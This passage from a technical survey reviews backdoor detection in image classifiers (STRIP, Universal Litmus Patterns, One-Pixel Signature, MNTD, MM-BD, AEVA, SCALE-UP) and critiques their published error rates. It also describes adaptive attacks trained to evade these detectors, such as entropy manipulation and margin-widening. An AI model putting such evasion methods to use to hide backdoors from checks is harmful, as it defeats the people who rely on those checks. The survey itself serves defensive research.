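Blending weakens the trigger without removing it. If the blend is a simple average, a white trigger pixel drops from 1 to 0.5, but the corner of the other digit image is almost always black, so nothing overlaps it. The strokes of the 8 also drop to half their brightness, but they overlap with the strokes of the other digit.

For example, suppose N is 3. For a clean image, the model might assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three digits for the first blend, 0.9 and 0.1 to two digits for the second, and 0.99 and 0.01 to two digits for the third. The entropies are 1.30, 0.47 and 0.08 bits, so their mean, H, is 0.62 bits. For a triggered image, the model might assign 0.999 to the target class and 0.001 to one other class for every blend, so H is 0.01 bits.

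H measures how uncertain the model is about each blend, on average, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a measure of how random the predicted classes are. Suppose the model labels four blends as 5, 3, 0 and 7, each with 100% confidence. The predictions all differ, but each has zero entropy, so H is zero and STRIP flags the image. Averaging the four sets of probabilities before taking the entropy would give 2 bits. STRIP therefore relies on blending to make the model less confident about clean images, not just to change its predictions. This leaves less room for error on an easy task, where the model stays more confident. The average H for clean images was about 0.2 bits on MNIST and about 1 bit on CIFAR-10.

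### Setting the threshold without a triggered image

To set the threshold, Gao and colleagues compute H for many clean images and assume the values follow a normal distribution. The threshold is the point in the lower tail that gives the chosen false rejection rate. For a rate of 1%, this point is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. On MNIST with the square trigger, the mean was 0.196 bits and the standard deviation 0.074, which gives 0.196 − 2.33 × 0.074 ≈ 0.024. The published threshold is 0.026.

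The assumption that clean entropies follow a bell curve fails at very low false rejection rates, because a bell curve extends below zero and entropy cannot. For a false rejection rate of 0.05% on MNIST, the calculation gives a negative threshold, which would never flag anything. A follow-up paper, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019), avoids this problem by ranking the clean entropies. With 2,000 clean images and a false rejection rate of 1%, the threshold is the 20th lowest value.

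They also found that the images used for blending need not resemble the model's training images. Blending with traffic signs worked for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and blending with CIFAR-10 photographs worked for a traffic-sign classifier. Any collection of pictures may therefore work for blending, but the defender still needs clean images like the training images to set the threshold.

The threshold comes from the model under test, so the defender doesn't have to train other models for comparison but does have to set a new threshold for each model. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the threshold was 0.026 bits for the MNIST square and 0.38 bits for one of the CIFAR-10 models.

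### Error rates

Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of dataset and trigger, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images and N = 100. The last four columns give the false acceptance rate at each false rejection rate (FRR). A dash marks a setting without a published result.

| Dataset and trigger | Mean clean entropy (bits) | 3% FRR | 2% FRR | 1% FRR | 0.5% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
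| MNIST, small square | 0.196 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 1.85% | – |
| MNIST, heart as large as the image | 0.189 | – | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small pattern | 0.97 | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large pattern | 1.11 | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, small pattern | 0.53 | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gao and colleagues write that in their case studies a false rejection rate of 1% always kept the false acceptance rate below 1%, but they report a false acceptance rate of 1.85% for the MNIST square, or 37 of the 2,000 triggered images. In the abstract, they claim only that the rate is below 1% overall, which is true of the average of the five cases, 0.37%. For the square, the rate fell below 1% only when the false rejection rate was set to 3%.

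All the errors occurred on MNIST, where clean entropies are lowest. On CIFAR-10, the entropies of clean and triggered images did not overlap. With the small pattern, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029 bits and the highest of any triggered image was 7.74 × 10⁻⁹ bits. With the large pattern, the two values were 0.092 and 0.005 bits. For each pattern, a threshold between the two values makes no errors on these images, but with 2,000 images of each kind, a true error rate of up to about 0.15% would still be consistent with seeing no errors.

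STRIP also missed more triggered images when the model was less accurate. Gao and colleagues repeated the test with the large CIFAR-10 pattern on a shallower network, which classified about 70% of clean images correctly, compared with 87% for the original. STRIP missed 0.6% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 1%, and 0.9% at a rate of 0.5%.

Gao and colleagues looked at triggered images that STRIP had passed as clean and found that the model had not assigned most of them to the target class. A false acceptance rate that counts every image with a trigger therefore overstates how often attacks succeed undetected.

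### The cost of a check

STRIP runs the model N extra times for every incoming image. The defender chooses N by increasing it until the standard deviation of the clean images' entropies stops changing much. On GTSRB, N = 10 was enough to separate clean from triggered images completely.

With N = 10, blending took 0.1 milliseconds and the ten extra predictions took 6.025, or 6.125 milliseconds in total. An ordinary prediction took 4.63 milliseconds. Ten predictions took little longer than one because the hardware processes them as a batch. Gao and colleagues describe STRIP as taking 1.32 times longer than the original prediction. This figure compares the check alone with the prediction alone, not the total time with and without STRIP. If the system runs the prediction and the check one after the other, each image takes 10.755 milliseconds, or 2.3 times as long as before. Running them in parallel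 would shorten the wait but require more hardware.

The error rates in the table are for N = 100, so they do not show how well the setting that takes less computation works on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

### Transparent, large and multiple triggers

Neural Cleanse had clear weaknesses, and Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on several of the same attacks, using CIFAR-10 throughout.

They first made the small pattern partly transparent. At 90% transparency (a mask value of 0.1), the trigger is almost invisible, but its attack success rate was still 99.93%. At a false rejection rate of 0.5%, STRIP missed 0.1% of the triggered images at this transparency and none at transparencies from 50% to 80%. However, there was no longer a clear gap between clean and triggered images. At 90%, the highest triggered entropy was 0.62 bits, well above the lowest clean entropy of 0.06 bits. Making the trigger even fainter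 might reduce detection further, but would probably also lower the attack success rate.

The large trigger was the Hello Kitty cartoon from the blended attack, at 70% transparency. The attack succeeded 99.98% of the time. STRIP again made no errors, but the lowest clean entropy (0.0035 bits) was only slightly above the highest triggered entropy (0.0024 bits). Large triggers are harder for Neural Cleanse because the pattern it recovers grows with the trigger, until the target class no longer stands out. On GTSRB, Wang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse missed white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. Gao and colleagues also compare STRIP with SentiNet, a detector that cuts out the part of an image that most affects the prediction and pastes it onto other images. If the trigger covers most of the image, the cut-out also covers most of the other images, so the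 result is hard to interpret.

To test STRIP against multiple triggers, Gao and colleagues put ten backdoors into one model, each with its own trigger and target class. All ten had an attack success rate of 100%. At a false rejection rate of 0.5%, STRIP missed none of the triggered images for most target classes and 0.1% for airplanes, the worst class. It also made no errors when all ten triggers shared a single target. Neural Cleanse has trouble with many target classes because it looks for a class that differs from the rest. On GTSRB, detection with Neural Cleanse became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes were targets. STRIP examines one image at a time, so other backdoors in the model make little difference to the result.

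These variations changed the appearance and number of triggers, but each trigger still worked on any image and kept working after blending. STRIP's good results are therefore weak evidence that it can detect attacks without those properties, and STRIP later did much worse on some triggers that vary from image to image.

### A public model with a weaker backdoor

In the follow-up paper, Gao and colleagues also tested a backdoored traffic-sign classifier that the Neural Cleanse researchers had made public. Its trigger, a small white square, had an attack success rate of 97.44%. STRIP missed 7.30% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 3%, and 5.95% at a false rejection rate of 5%. Both miss rates are much higher than any in the first paper. Gao and colleagues nevertheless state in the follow-up's abstract that both error rates were always 0% for images.

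Gao and colleagues attribute the result to the weaker backdoor. In their view, STRIP detects strong attacks most easily, and an attacker who weakens the trigger to avoid detection loses much of the attack's benefit. This explains only part of the result. The trigger failed on 2.56% of the images. Even if STRIP missed all of these, another 4.7% of all triggered images fooled the model and passed the check. An attacker might accept a 97% success rate in exchange for getting those images past STRIP.

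The backdoor came from another group, but the test was still the work of STRIP's own developers.

### Triggers that work only on some classes

The clearest failure in the original paper concerns source-specific triggers. Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 model in which the small pattern turned images of seven source classes, from airplanes to frogs, into horses. The trigger's average success rate was 98.20% on these classes, but only 19.7% on ships and 12.4% on trucks, which were not source classes.

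The entropies of triggered images from the source classes had a different distribution from those of clean images, but the two distributions overlapped. Someone with examples of both could choose a sensible threshold, but the customer has only clean images, and a threshold based on those does not isolate the triggered ones. Gao and colleagues give no false acceptance rate for this test and conclude that STRIP appears to be ineffective against such triggers.

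The likely reason is that blending adds content from other classes. When the defender blends a triggered airplane with a ship, the model receives the trigger together with content for which it has learned to ignore the trigger. For some blends, the model then no longer confidently predicts "horse", which raises the average entropy. Very low entropies were still more likely to come from triggered images, so an analyst could inspect the lowest-entropy images offline. That might expose the attack afterwards, but it wouldn't stop a triggered image as it arrives.

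Gao and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that source-specific attacks are harder in some settings, such as federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and an attacker cannot alter classes held by others. This does not help a customer whose supplier controls the whole training set. Gao and colleagues also suggest that an attacker interested only in certain inputs might prefer adversarial examples, which are small changes computed to fool an unaltered model. But they also acknowledge that such changes are hard to reproduce in front of a camera, while a sticker on a sign is easy.

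To detect source-specific triggers, Wang and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to search for a trigger for each pair of source and target classes. It found a single-pair backdoor on MNIST, but with 43 traffic signs it needs 1,806 searches instead of 43. Activation clustering and spectral signatures may even work better against source-specific attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest that activation clustering works because poisoned images still resemble their source class inside the network, and Tran and colleagues ran most of their tests of spectral signatures with a single source class. Neither group trained its models to ignore the trigger on other classes, so their attacks were simpler than the one that defeated STRIP. Both methods also need the training data, which STRIP's customer doesn't have.

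The follow-up paper still listed class-specific triggers as an open challenge.

### Models trained to equalise entropy

A source-specific trigger avoids STRIP as a side effect. Gao and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, which they call entropy manipulation, to remove the difference that STRIP measures. They trained a CIFAR-10 model to produce similar entropy distributions for blended images with and without the trigger, so low entropy no longer identified a trigger. The attack success rate was 99.95%, and clean accuracy was 86.61%, close to the 87.34% of the ordinary backdoored model.

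To detect this manipulation, Gao and colleagues proposed checking the entropies of blended clean images before using the model. In the manipulated model, these entropies were always above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, and no longer followed a bell curve. In the ordinary backdoored model with the same trigger, they averaged 1.11 bits. The manipulated model's training had made it uncertain about blended images in general, including those without a trigger. A customer could notice this using clean images alone and reject the model. Gao and colleagues saw the same abnormal pattern on GTSRB.

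The customer can then tell that something is wrong with the model but not which images carry a trigger, so STRIP becomes a model-level detection method. Even this detection depends on a side effect of the one manipulation that Gao and colleagues tried. They did not test an attack that raises the entropy of triggered images to a normal level while leaving clean images alone, and such an attack would leave neither warning sign. They also gave no rule for how high clean entropy must be to count as suspicious. Average clean entropy in their other tests ranged from 0.19 to 1.11 bits, so a moderate increase could pass as a normal property of the dataset, although a value near the maximum possible would be easy to notice.

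## 2019–2022: Judging a whole model by its answers to probe inputs

STRIP can detect a trigger only after someone has used it, and Neural Cleanse has to run a separate search for every class. From 2019, several groups tried a quicker way to check a model before use. They gave each model the same few artificial images and judged it by the logits or probabilities it returned.

### Turning a model into a list of numbers

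A defender can rarely compare the weights of two networks directly, because the networks may differ in depth, width and type of layer. But networks that sort images into the same classes have outputs of the same form. The defender can therefore feed each model the same k images, called probes, and record its m outputs for each one. These k × m numbers are the model's signature. Ten probes give 100 numbers for a digit classifier, which has 10 classes, and 430 for a classifier of German traffic signs, which has 43.

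A second, much smaller classifier can learn to tell the signatures of backdoored models from those of clean ones. It needs examples of both, so the defender trains many networks, some on clean data and some on data the defender has poisoned. Many papers call these networks "shadow models".

A backdoored model behaves like a clean one on most inputs, so its output probabilities on arbitrary probes may hardly differ from a clean model's. Detection therefore depends heavily on the choice of probes.

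### Universal Litmus Patterns

In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues optimized the probes through training. They first trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, half of them backdoored. For MNIST, they trained 900 clean networks and 900 backdoored ones, ten for each of the 90 possible pairs of source and target class. The triggers were 20 handmade patches of five by five pixels, or seven by seven on Tiny-ImageNet. They used ten of the patches in the reference models and the other ten in the models kept for testing.

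They then optimised the probes and the final classifier together:

minimise over z₁, …, z_M and h: Σₙ L(h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ) + λ Σₘ R(zₘ)

Here z₁ to z_M are the probe images, fₙ(z) is reference model n's logits for probe z, and cₙ indicates whether that model is clean or backdoored. The classifier h takes all the logits in one list and returns the probability of a backdoor. L is the loss for misclassifying a model. R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the weight λ sets how strongly this penalty pushes the probes to be smooth.

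The weights of the reference models stay fixed during this step. The algorithm traces each error of h back through the reference model to the pixels of the probes, and adjusts the pixels and h to reduce these errors. Kolouri and colleagues also switched off random neurons in the reference models so that the probes would not depend on the details of one architecture.

To test an unseen model, the defender runs it once on each probe and passes the logits to h. This takes about 20 milliseconds for a traffic-sign model, compared with about 30 minutes for Kolouri and colleagues' version of Neural Cleanse. The table gives the AUROC on held-out models and includes random-noise probes as a baseline to show whether designing the probes improves detection.

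| Dataset and type of network | Clean and backdoored models | One probe | Five probes | Ten probes | Ten noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG | 900 + 900 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 500 + 500 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| GTSRB, VGG | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| GTSRB, ResNet | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

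Noise probes were useful on the handwritten digits but little better than guessing on the other datasets. Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each optimised probe becomes a collage of many possible triggers, so a backdoored model is likely to react to some part of it. The large gain from using five probes instead of one on CIFAR-10 fits this idea, though they did not test it directly.

The test was stricter on GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet than on the other datasets because the test models for those two also had pairs of source and target classes that no backdoored reference model had. But every trigger was a small patch from the same handmade set, so the "unseen" triggers closely resembled the seen ones.

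The method uses logits, but a defender who sees only probabilities loses little, because their logarithms preserve the differences between the logits.

### One-pixel signatures

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, avoid designing probes altogether. They start from a black image and change one pixel at a time. For each pixel, they try all 256 levels of brightness and record the highest probability that each class reaches:

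Sₖ(i, j) = the largest value of p(class k | black image with pixel (i, j) set to v), over all v from 0 to 1

The result is one picture per class, where a bright spot marks a pixel that can by itself raise the probability of that class. The paper describes the recorded value as the largest change in the prediction, but the formula keeps only the highest probability, so pixels that lower a class's probability don't show up.

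A network that has learned to respond to a small patch depends heavily on a few neighbouring pixels, which should produce a peak in its signature. The average signature peaked at 0.33 for backdoored MNIST models and 0.27 for clean ones. On GTSRB, the peaks were 0.08 and 0.03. The differences between these averages are too small to identify individual backdoored models by eye, so Huang and colleagues trained a small image classifier to identify them from their signatures.

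They built that classifier from 300 clean and 300 backdoored models per dataset and tested it on another 300 of each. For a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they used 100 of each to build it and 100 of each to test it. The triggers were random patches in the reference models and pictures from Fashion-MNIST in the test models, so the two sets differed more than in the work of Kolouri and colleagues. The classifier judged 95.7% of models correctly on MNIST, 94.6% on Fashion-MNIST, 88.5% on GTSRB and 88.7% on ImageNet, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

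The method needs only output probabilities, but it requires many queries. A 28-by-28 digit image takes 28 × 28 × 256 = 200,704 queries, and a 224-by-224 photograph would take 12.8 million unless the defender tried fewer brightness levels. The method can work with few reference models. On MNIST, 25 clean and 25 backdoored models were enough for about 95% accuracy, while GTSRB took 175 of each to reach 87.3%.

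Huang and colleagues used only compact triggers. A signature built by changing one pixel at a time might well miss a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, because such a pattern changes the prediction only when many pixels are altered together.

### Meta neural analysis

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed MNTD in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. Like Kolouri and colleagues, they optimised the probes together with the final classifier. They used ten probes and a two-layer classifier.

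MNTD differs mainly in the variety of its backdoored reference models. For each one, the defender randomly chooses the trigger's shape, position, pixel values and transparency, the target class, and a poisoning rate between 5% and 50%. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 backdoored models this way and 2,048 clean ones, which took about 14 hours for MNIST on one graphics card. Checking a model then took under three milliseconds.

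On MNIST, the AUROC was 0.998 for patches and above 0.999 for blended triggers. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.92 and 0.95, respectively. Xu and colleagues also tried a version that trained only on clean models and flagged any model that looked different. Its AUROC on the same four tasks ranged from no better than chance to 0.74. Clean models evidently differ in too many ways for a detector to recognise a backdoor without training on backdoored examples.

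### How closely the reference models must match

The main objection to all three methods is that a defender does not know how the attacker built the suspect model. If the reference models differ from it in architecture, training images or type of trigger, a detector trained on them may not work on the suspect model. Each group tested the effect of some of these differences.

| What differed from the reference models | Detector and dataset | Score with a match | Score without a match |
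|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the patch | Litmus patterns, GTSRB | 0.88–0.96 AUROC | 0.80–0.83 AUROC |
| Architecture | One-pixel signature, MNIST | 95.7% correct | 76.5–85.2% correct |
| Architecture | MNTD, cats and dogs | – | 0.81–0.90 AUROC |
| Training images | MNTD, MNIST patches | 0.998 AUROC | 0.988 AUROC |
| Training images | MNTD, CIFAR-10 patches | 0.92 AUROC | 0.83 AUROC |
| Shape of the trigger | MNTD, CIFAR-10 | 0.92 AUROC | 0.89–0.98 AUROC |

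Most of the mismatches in the table lower the detectors' scores, but none makes the detectors useless. The cats-and-dogs scores are rough because Xu and colleagues had only 32 test models per architecture. MNTD also did well on attacks outside its reference set, scoring above 0.98 on all-to-all attacks and at least 0.92 on two attacks that change a finished model instead of poisoning its training data.

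An architecture mismatch is the easiest to avoid, because a buyer who has downloaded a model can see its architecture and train reference models to match. The buyer cannot look up the trigger, however, and another group's results on unfamiliar triggers were much less favourable to MNTD. In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) trained MNTD with its official code and tested it on 30 CIFAR-10 models for each kind of attack. It caught 83% of the models whose trigger was a patch of random pixels, like the patches in its reference set. When the patch had a single colour, it caught 30%. When the trigger was one slightly brightened pixel, it caught 7% or 10%, depending on the number of source classes. MNTD also flagged 27% of the clean models, a higher rate than for the models with one-pixel backdoors.

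Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, although they say they chose the best threshold for each competitor. Their models were also more accurate on clean images than those in the original tests (about 91% compared with 61%), which may explain part of the drop. Still, switching between random pixels and a single colour is a small change for an attacker. Overfitting to the reference models also became a problem in the TrojAI programme's independent tests.

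Another, more practical objection is that someone who can train hundreds of good clean models for a task could use one of them instead of the suspect model. Xu and colleagues answered this by successfully training their detector with reference models that were far worse than the suspect model. These reference models learned from only 2% of the training images and were 39% accurate on CIFAR-10. Kolouri and colleagues used networks that were close to the state of the art, so their experiments do not show whether poor ones would also work.

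### An attacker who knows the probes

Both groups that optimise their probes also tested an adaptive attack, in which an attacker who knew the probes and the final classifier trained a backdoored model to produce clean-looking outputs on those probes. Kolouri and colleagues found that such models could bypass their detector. Against ordinary MNTD, the attack always worked, with almost no loss of clean accuracy or attack success.

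Xu and colleagues responded by keeping part of the detector secret. The defender gives the final classifier random weights, keeps them fixed and optimises only the probes, so the attacker can prepare only for a different detector of the same kind. Against the adaptive attack, this version had an AUROC of 0.89 for patches and 0.82 for blended triggers on MNIST, and 0.95 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10. Even without the adaptive attack, the change lowered the AUROC for blended triggers on CIFAR-10 from 0.95 to 0.84.

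### A margin for every class

Wang and colleagues proposed MM-BD, which needs no reference models or clean images. Like Neural Cleanse, it compares the suspect model's classes with one another, but it makes no assumption about the form of the trigger.

For an image x and a class c, the margin is the logit of c minus the highest logit among the other classes. If the logits for three classes are 9, 4 and 1, the margin of the first class is 5. MM-BD asks how large the margin of each class can become for any image at all, including images that look like nothing. It works as follows:

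1. Choose a class c and start from an image of random pixels.
2. Adjust the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the margin of c, keeping every pixel between black and white, until the margin stops growing.
3. Repeat this from 30 random starting images and keep the largest margin, r_c.
4. Do the same for every other class.
5. Set aside the largest of these margins, r_max, and fit a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the gamma distribution, to the rest.
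6. Compute how surprising r_max would be if it came from the same distribution, and flag the model if the answer is below 0.05.

With K classes, the number in the last step is

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1)

where H(r) is the share of the fitted distribution that lies below r. The exponent is there because r_max is the largest of several values, and the largest of many ordinary values is often fairly high.

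In an invented example, a ten-class model has maximum margins of 17, 20, 15, 30, 22, 16, 19, 14, 21 and 18. The largest, 30, belongs to the fourth class. The other nine have a mean of 18 and a variance of 7.5, and a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance has about 0.01% of its area above 30. So H is about 0.9999, and p is about 1 − 0.9999⁹, or 0.0009. MM-BD flags the model and identifies the fourth class as the target.

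If the fourth margin were 24 instead, about 2.1% of the distribution would lie above it. The model would pass, because p would be 1 − 0.979⁹, or about 0.17, even though a margin that large looks unusual for a single class. In this example, the detector raises an alarm only if the margin exceeds about 25.7.

The gap between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. At a margin of 18, the runner-up therefore has about 15 billionths of the winner's probability, and at a margin of 30, it has less than a ten-trillionth. A service that rounds to six decimal places would report a confidence of 1 in both cases, so a user who sees only the reported confidence could not tell them apart. MM-BD's search also follows gradients through the network, so in practice the method requires white-box access.

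### Why poisoning widens the target's margin

Wang and colleagues start from a difference in how networks learn triggers and ordinary features. Photos of birds vary in species, pose and lighting, so a network has to use many features to recognize a bird. A trigger looks nearly the same in every poisoned image and is repeatedly paired with the same label, so the network overfits to it.

A simple model shows why the effect should be large. Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and after training, the logit for each training image's label is at least τ above every other logit. The stop-sign logit is then at least τ above the speed-limit logit on a clean stop sign from the training set, and at least τ below it on a poisoned copy labelled "speed limit". The two images differ only in the trigger, so the trigger must shift the gap between the logits by at least 2τ. In such a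 model, it shifts the gap by the same amount on any image. Adding the trigger to a real speed-limit sign, where the speed-limit logit is already at least τ above the stop-sign logit, would therefore raise the gap to at least 3τ.

This derivation gives only minimum values. It does not rule out a clean class with an even wider margin, and real networks are not weighted sums. The experiments are nonetheless consistent with it. Wang and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 model with a one-pixel backdoor whose target was "deer" and searched for the image with the highest deer logit. The logits of the other nine classes were much lower than in a clean model, although the search was not designed to lower them. The backdoor thus raises the target's logit and lowers the others, and both effects increase the margin.

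MM-BD also avoids some false alarms by maximising the margin instead of the logit alone. In a clean Tiny-ImageNet model, the image with the highest logit for "plunger" also had a high logit for "drumstick", because the objects look alike. If MM-BD maximised only the logit, the many classes with a similar-looking class would get small margins, and the few without one would stand out and be wrongly flagged.

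### Clean classes that stand out

A clean class can have an unusually wide margin without any attack, for example because the training data is unbalanced. Wang and colleagues trained clean models on 1,000 images from each of nine CIFAR-10 classes and a growing number of truck images. MM-BD tolerated a moderate surplus of truck images but raised false alarms when the surplus became severe. Developers often correct such imbalances by oversampling rare classes, but a buyer may not know whether they did.

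Detection is harder when the real images of a class all look very much alike, because the network may learn a feature they share as strongly as it would learn a trigger. Wang and colleagues say that telling the two apart in general remains an open problem. They also showed that a developer could widen a clean class's margin on purpose. This made MM-BD flag a harmless model as backdoored, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹, though an honest developer would have no reason to do it.

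The number of classes also matters, because with ten classes the detector has only nine values from which to estimate what is normal. At a threshold of 0.05, 5% of clean models should in theory trigger false alarms, but on CIFAR-10 11.3% did. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed the false alarms but reduced the share of backdoored models detected from 91.3% to 82.3%.

### Tests on four datasets

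Wang and colleagues tested five triggers. Two brighten existing pixels, one by adding 3 out of 255 to every other pixel in a chessboard pattern and the other by adding 75 to a single pixel. The other three are a patch of random pixels, a patch of one colour and a patch blended in at 20%. On CIFAR-10, they also compared attacks that used one source class with attacks that used all nine. They counted a detection only if MM-BD named the right target class. The percentages for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and GTSRB are based on 30 models each, and those for Tiny-ImageNet on ten. Cells with a fraction come from a separate run.

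| Models | CIFAR-10, one source class | CIFAR-10, nine source classes | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard, detected | 87% | 90% | 6 of 10 | – | 73% |
| Single pixel, detected | 83% | 100% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Random patch, detected | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 10 of 10 |
| One-colour patch, detected | 77% | 100% | 90% | – | 87% |
| Blended patch, detected | 87% | 100% | 10 of 10 | – | 100% |
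| Clean, wrongly flagged | 13% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

MM-BD detected every type of trigger well, whereas each competing detector mostly missed at least one type. The chessboard trigger, which changes every part of the picture very slightly, was the hardest for MM-BD to detect on two of the datasets. MM-BD also detected fewer attacks with a single source class, an average of 85% compared with 98% for attacks with nine. But it performed far better on these attacks than STRIP did on source-specific triggers, because MM-BD does not mix in content from other classes.

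The false alarm rates are uncertain, since the true rate could be as high as 26% even if none of ten clean Tiny-ImageNet models triggers an alarm. Checking a model took 27 seconds on CIFAR-10 and about eight minutes on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes to search.

The theory depends on the trigger being repeated, so triggers that change from image to image were a harder test. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected all ten models backdoored with WaNet and eight of ten backdoored with the input-aware attack. Wang and colleagues argue that such triggers still resemble one another inside the network even though their pixels differ, so the network overfits to what they share.

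Their results for clean-label attacks show how closely the margin follows the strength of the backdoor. Their four poisoning rates must be shares of the target class, since the highest is 25% and that class makes up only 10% of CIFAR-10.

| Poisoning rate in the target class | Attack success rate | Models detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 |
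| 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 |

At the lowest poisoning rate, MM-BD misses most of the models, but the backdoor in them hardly works. At 1.5%, the trigger works two times out of three and the model has a 40% chance of passing the check, which could appeal to an attacker.

### Attacks that leave no outlier

MM-BD needs some classes that are not targets, because it uses their margins to define what is normal. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target and every margin may be wide, so none stands out. Wang and colleagues compared ten models attacked this way with ten clean ones and found that the size of the margins still separated the two groups almost perfectly. To use this difference, a defender would need a threshold from elsewhere, such as clean models for the same task, which would bring back the need for reference models.

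They also designed two adaptive attacks, both of which require control of training. The first narrowed the target class's margin to make it stand out less. At its strongest setting, it escaped detection, but clean accuracy and attack success fell moderately. The second also widened the margins of the other classes. The resulting model had an attack success rate of 96% and a clean accuracy of 88.8%, about three percentage points below normal, and its p-value of 0.34 was far too high for it to be flagged.

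Wang and colleagues stress how slow the attacks are. Ordinary training took 35 minutes in total, while a single pass through the data took 62 minutes for the first attack and nearly 11 hours for the second. This might deter a hobbyist, but a malicious cloud provider could easily afford 11 hours on one graphics card. The conference reviewers listed weakness against adaptive attacks as a concern, along with false alarms on datasets with few classes. Wang and colleagues accepted this assessment and printed it with the paper.

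### Searching through queries alone

A defender who can only query a model can estimate its gradients by changing an input slightly in many random directions and observing how the output responds. B3D (Dong and colleagues, 2021) does this with the output probabilities to look for a backdoor. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) uses only predicted labels and 40 clean images per class to look for small changes that push clean images into each class. For a backdoored model's target class, these changes tend to concentrate on the few pixels where the trigger sits, so AEVA measures their highest peak. In a test on CIFAR-10, about 47% of the peaks for the target class fell within the normal range, so AEVA takes the highest peak over several images. If five images were independent, all five peaks would fall within the normal range only about 2% of the time.

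AEVA judged at least 86.7% of models correctly across the tasks its developers tried, mostly with small, compact triggers. Because both methods have limited access to the model, they need many queries at every step of the search, and the defender has to repeat the search for each class. MNTD needs only ten queries to judge a finished model. If a service charges per query or limits the number of queries, this difference could determine which method a buyer can use.

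## 2023–2026: Predictions that stay the same under scaling

When Guo and colleagues ran STRIP on backdoored CIFAR-10 models, it separated BadNets images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.989. It scored 0.475 on WaNet and 0.498 on ISSBA, no better than guessing. Both triggers spread small changes over the whole picture, so when STRIP blends in a second picture, it probably disturbs the trigger as much as the content. A detector for these triggers has to alter the image in a way that disrupts ordinary content but not the trigger, and Guo and colleagues proposed doing this by making the image brighter.

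### Multiplying every pixel

In 2021, Li and colleagues found that raising the pixel values of a trigger did not weaken an attack and sometimes strengthened it. A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is cannot brighten it alone, so Guo and colleagues brightened the whole image by multiplying all pixel values by increasing factors. They then tracked the average confidence in the label the network first gave. In a clean network, this confidence fell whether or not the images carried a trigger. In networks backdoored with BadNets or ISSBA, it fell for clean images but stayed fairly level for triggered ones.

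Their detector, SCALE-UP, replaces confidence with a count, so it also works on services that return only the winning label. It checks an image in four steps:

1. Record the model's label for the image.
2. Make five copies, multiplying all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and reset any value above 1 to 1. This last operation is called clipping.
3. Run the model on the copies and compute the share that keep the original label.
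4. Flag the image if this share is above a threshold.

Suppose the model labels an image "horse". It also labels the copies scaled by 3, 5, 7 and 9 "horse", but labels the copy scaled by 11 "ship". Four of the five copies keep the original label, so the score is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, SCALE-UP flags the image.

The score can take only six values, which limits the choice of threshold. If 8% of clean images keep their label on all five copies, any threshold that rejects images at all will have a false rejection rate of at least 8%. More scaling factors would make the score finer but require more queries. Running the five copies through the network in one batch adds only about 5% to the normal prediction time, but a service that charges per query would still bill for all five.

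### A proof for a half-poisoned training set

Guo and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why the label holds. They replace the neural network with kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts by taking a weighted average of the training labels. Training images that look more like the input receive more weight:

weight of training image xᵢ for input x = exp(−2γ × squared distance between x and xᵢ)

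Here γ is a positive constant. The probability of the target class is the total weight of the training images with that label divided by the total weight of all training images. According to the theorem, as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones, the model assigns a triggered image multiplied by any factor n ≥ 1 to the target class.

For n = 1, suppose the training set contains every clean image and a poisoned copy of each. A new triggered image has the same trigger pixels as the poisoned copies, so it differs from each copy only outside the trigger, but it differs from that copy's clean original inside the trigger as well. Each copy is therefore closer to the new image than its original is, so the copies supply more than half of the total weight and the target class gets a probability above 0.5.

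For larger n, the proof also assumes that the difference between the trigger and the pixels it covers, multiplied by the trigger's brightness, averages about zero. This may not be true. If a trigger pixel of 0.3 covers a clean pixel of 0.8, tripling the trigger pixel gives 0.9, which is closer to 0.8 than to 0.3.

The theorem is a weak explanation of the experiments for other reasons too. It requires about half of the training images to be poisoned, whereas Guo and colleagues generally poisoned 5–10%. They argue, but do not prove, that a network that overfits to the trigger behaves similarly. The proof also ignores clipping and covers only triggered images, so it does not show that the predicted labels of clean images change under scaling, which the detector relies on just as much.

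### Adjusting for the class

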